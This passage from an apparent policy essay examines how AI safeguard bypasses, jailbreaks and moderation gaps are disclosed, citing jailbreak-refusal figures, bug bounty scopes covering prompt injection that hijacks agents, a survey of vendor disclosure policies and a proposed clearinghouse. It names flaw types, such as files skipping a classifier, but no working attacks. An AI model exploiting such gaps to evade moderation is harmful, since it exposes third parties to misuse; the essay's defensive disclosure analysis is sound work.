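The published figures for GPT-6 Astra are even less relevant to coverage. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the model itself became harder to manipulate, but the figures don't show whether moderation runs on every route.

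UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report gives a broader picture, based on two years of testing. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), safeguards were improving, but every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The government also reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had increased roughly 40-fold.

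That is substantial progress against one kind of attack, but it does not measure coverage. The six hours spent on GPT-5.5 cannot be added to the trend either, because the target and the kind of misuse may have been different.

### Why there is no public technical record

Security researchers often track software flaws by CVE identifiers, which are public reference numbers. OpenAI can assign these to flaws in its own products, and each published entry links to an advisory from the company. An entry for the 2025 flaws could have given outsiders a shared description and a place to look for updates.

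The flaws would almost certainly not qualify for a CVE identifier under the *CVE assignment policy* that OpenAI (2025) published on 20 November. OpenAI does not assign identifiers to misconfigurations, and generally doesn't assign them to server-side issues, which presumably include flaws in moderation. The policy also excludes jailbreaks and "policy bypasses", which might cover content that evades moderation. OpenAI published the policy two months after it reported the flaws, so the policy isn't the reason they had no identifier in September, but it makes a later one unlikely.

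When a flaw affects software on a customer's computer, the customer may need to install an update and has to know which version is safe. OpenAI can repair its own servers without any action from users, which is a practical reason to treat server-side flaws differently. For a moderation flaw, however, this leaves the public with no routine way to learn that the flaw existed, how long it lasted or whether it came back.

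### What outsiders can report

Ten days before OpenAI's announcement, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) discussed in *From bugs to bypasses* (2025) how far methods from cyber security could help companies handle reports of safeguard bypasses. They broadly welcomed new bug bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which reward outsiders for reporting bypasses.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* (2025), UK AISI and the NCSC recommended that a disclosure programme have a clear scope, and that a company review its safeguards and address known weaknesses before inviting reports. They also recommended making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers. They warned that sorting and managing reports could take considerable work, and that a bounty programme does not by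 itself make a model safer. They left open how public such programmes should be and how to judge the severity of a bypass when the reporter doesn't know how the model is deployed.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that might not count as conventional security vulnerabilities. It accepts several kinds of report:

- Attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or act harmfully, provided they work at least half the time.
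- Other plausible and material harm caused by OpenAI's agents, including disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website at scale.
- Leaks of proprietary information, including information about a model's reasoning.
- Ways to evade account bans, manipulate signals of an account's trustworthiness or get past controls on automated use.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns focused on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It also ran a biological-risk bounty for GPT-5.5, in which selected researchers tried to solve a series of challenges with a single jailbreak.

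A moderation gap might still qualify for the public programme, because OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they create direct paths to "user harm" and have discrete remedies. A configuration flaw usually has a discrete remedy, but in biological misuse the user is the attacker and the likely victims are other people. OpenAI's decision would therefore depend on how broadly it reads "user harm".

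OpenAI's rules are fairly typical of an industry that has not agreed on what counts as a reportable AI flaw. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies from nine product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found 168 reporting policies by searching company websites, bug bounty platforms and the wider web. They categorized the passages about AI and used archived pages to trace how the policies had changed.

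They found that 96 companies, or 36%, had no public reporting channel. About 40% ran programmes offering payment, and another 16% accepted reports through a formal programme without payment. Only 48 companies, or 18%, explicitly mentioned AI-related flaws. The share that accepted reports varied greatly with the kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Share treating it as in scope |
|---|---|
| Traditional security flaws | 90% |
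| Extraction of a model | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

These percentages presumably refer to the policies that address each kind of flaw, since most of the 264 companies did not mention AI flaws at all. Moderation gaps have no separate row. A company would probably accept a report of one if it treated the gap as a traditional security flaw, but probably not if it treated it as a jailbreak. Piao and colleagues measured written policies, so their figures do not show how well companies respond to reports.

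### Secrecy and disclosure

The best argument for secrecy is that details help attackers, perhaps especially with configuration flaws. Even after a repair, attackers could use a precise description to work out where to look in the next release or in a competitor's product. OpenAI keeps such details in an internal report, and its public account of GPT-5.6's safeguards is a summary of that report.

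But other developers could use the same description to check their own products. If one company had forgotten to send attached files to its classifier, for example, another with a similar design could test for that mistake in an afternoon. Companies might make the same type of mistake even though the exact setting would probably differ. Disclosure would also help customers and governments judge how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies repair them.

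These arguments are partly compatible, because a company can share different details with different people at different times. It could tell other developers about a flaw privately while repairing it, then publish the type of flaw and the repair date without explaining how to exploit it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has already arranged an agreement for sharing safety information. OpenAI has not said whether it told other developers about the 2025 flaws.

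In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave proposed a system along these lines in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research organisation, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers. Both have found jailbreaks, so they know the difficulties of reporting them but would also benefit from better treatment of researchers.

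They object most strongly to broad non-disclosure agreements. The agreement for OpenAI's biological bounty covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications, so researchers may be unable to tell governments or other affected developers what they found. Outside the programme, trying to obtain harmful output can violate a developer's usage policies, and legal protections for security research may not apply. An independent researcher checking OpenAI's 2025 repairs could face the same risks.

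Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is repaired or a set period has passed. They also want exceptions for sharing with governments and other affected developers, published criteria for judging severity, and reporting channels that stay open all year. Anthropic already runs a less restrictive programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies.

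In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would vet people who submit reports, grade the flaws consistently and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to fix the flaws before researchers could publish them. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how frequent and severe jailbreaks are and how long each developer took to fix them. It would be modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws since 1988.

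Google has argued that disclosure programmes are a poor fit for jailbreaks because fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Google's objection applies even less to configuration flaws, which are usually simpler to fix.

UK AISI already had access and could contact OpenAI directly, so it did not need a clearinghouse to find the 2025 flaws. A clearinghouse could have helped afterwards by recording when OpenAI learned of each flaw and when it fixed it. To confirm that a fix worked, someone would still have to test the released product with enough access to see whether moderation had run.

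Getting companies to participate would also be a problem. A written record of a flaw might help someone sue the developer, so companies have a reason not to acknowledge reports. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. It also depends on AI companies choosing to take part.
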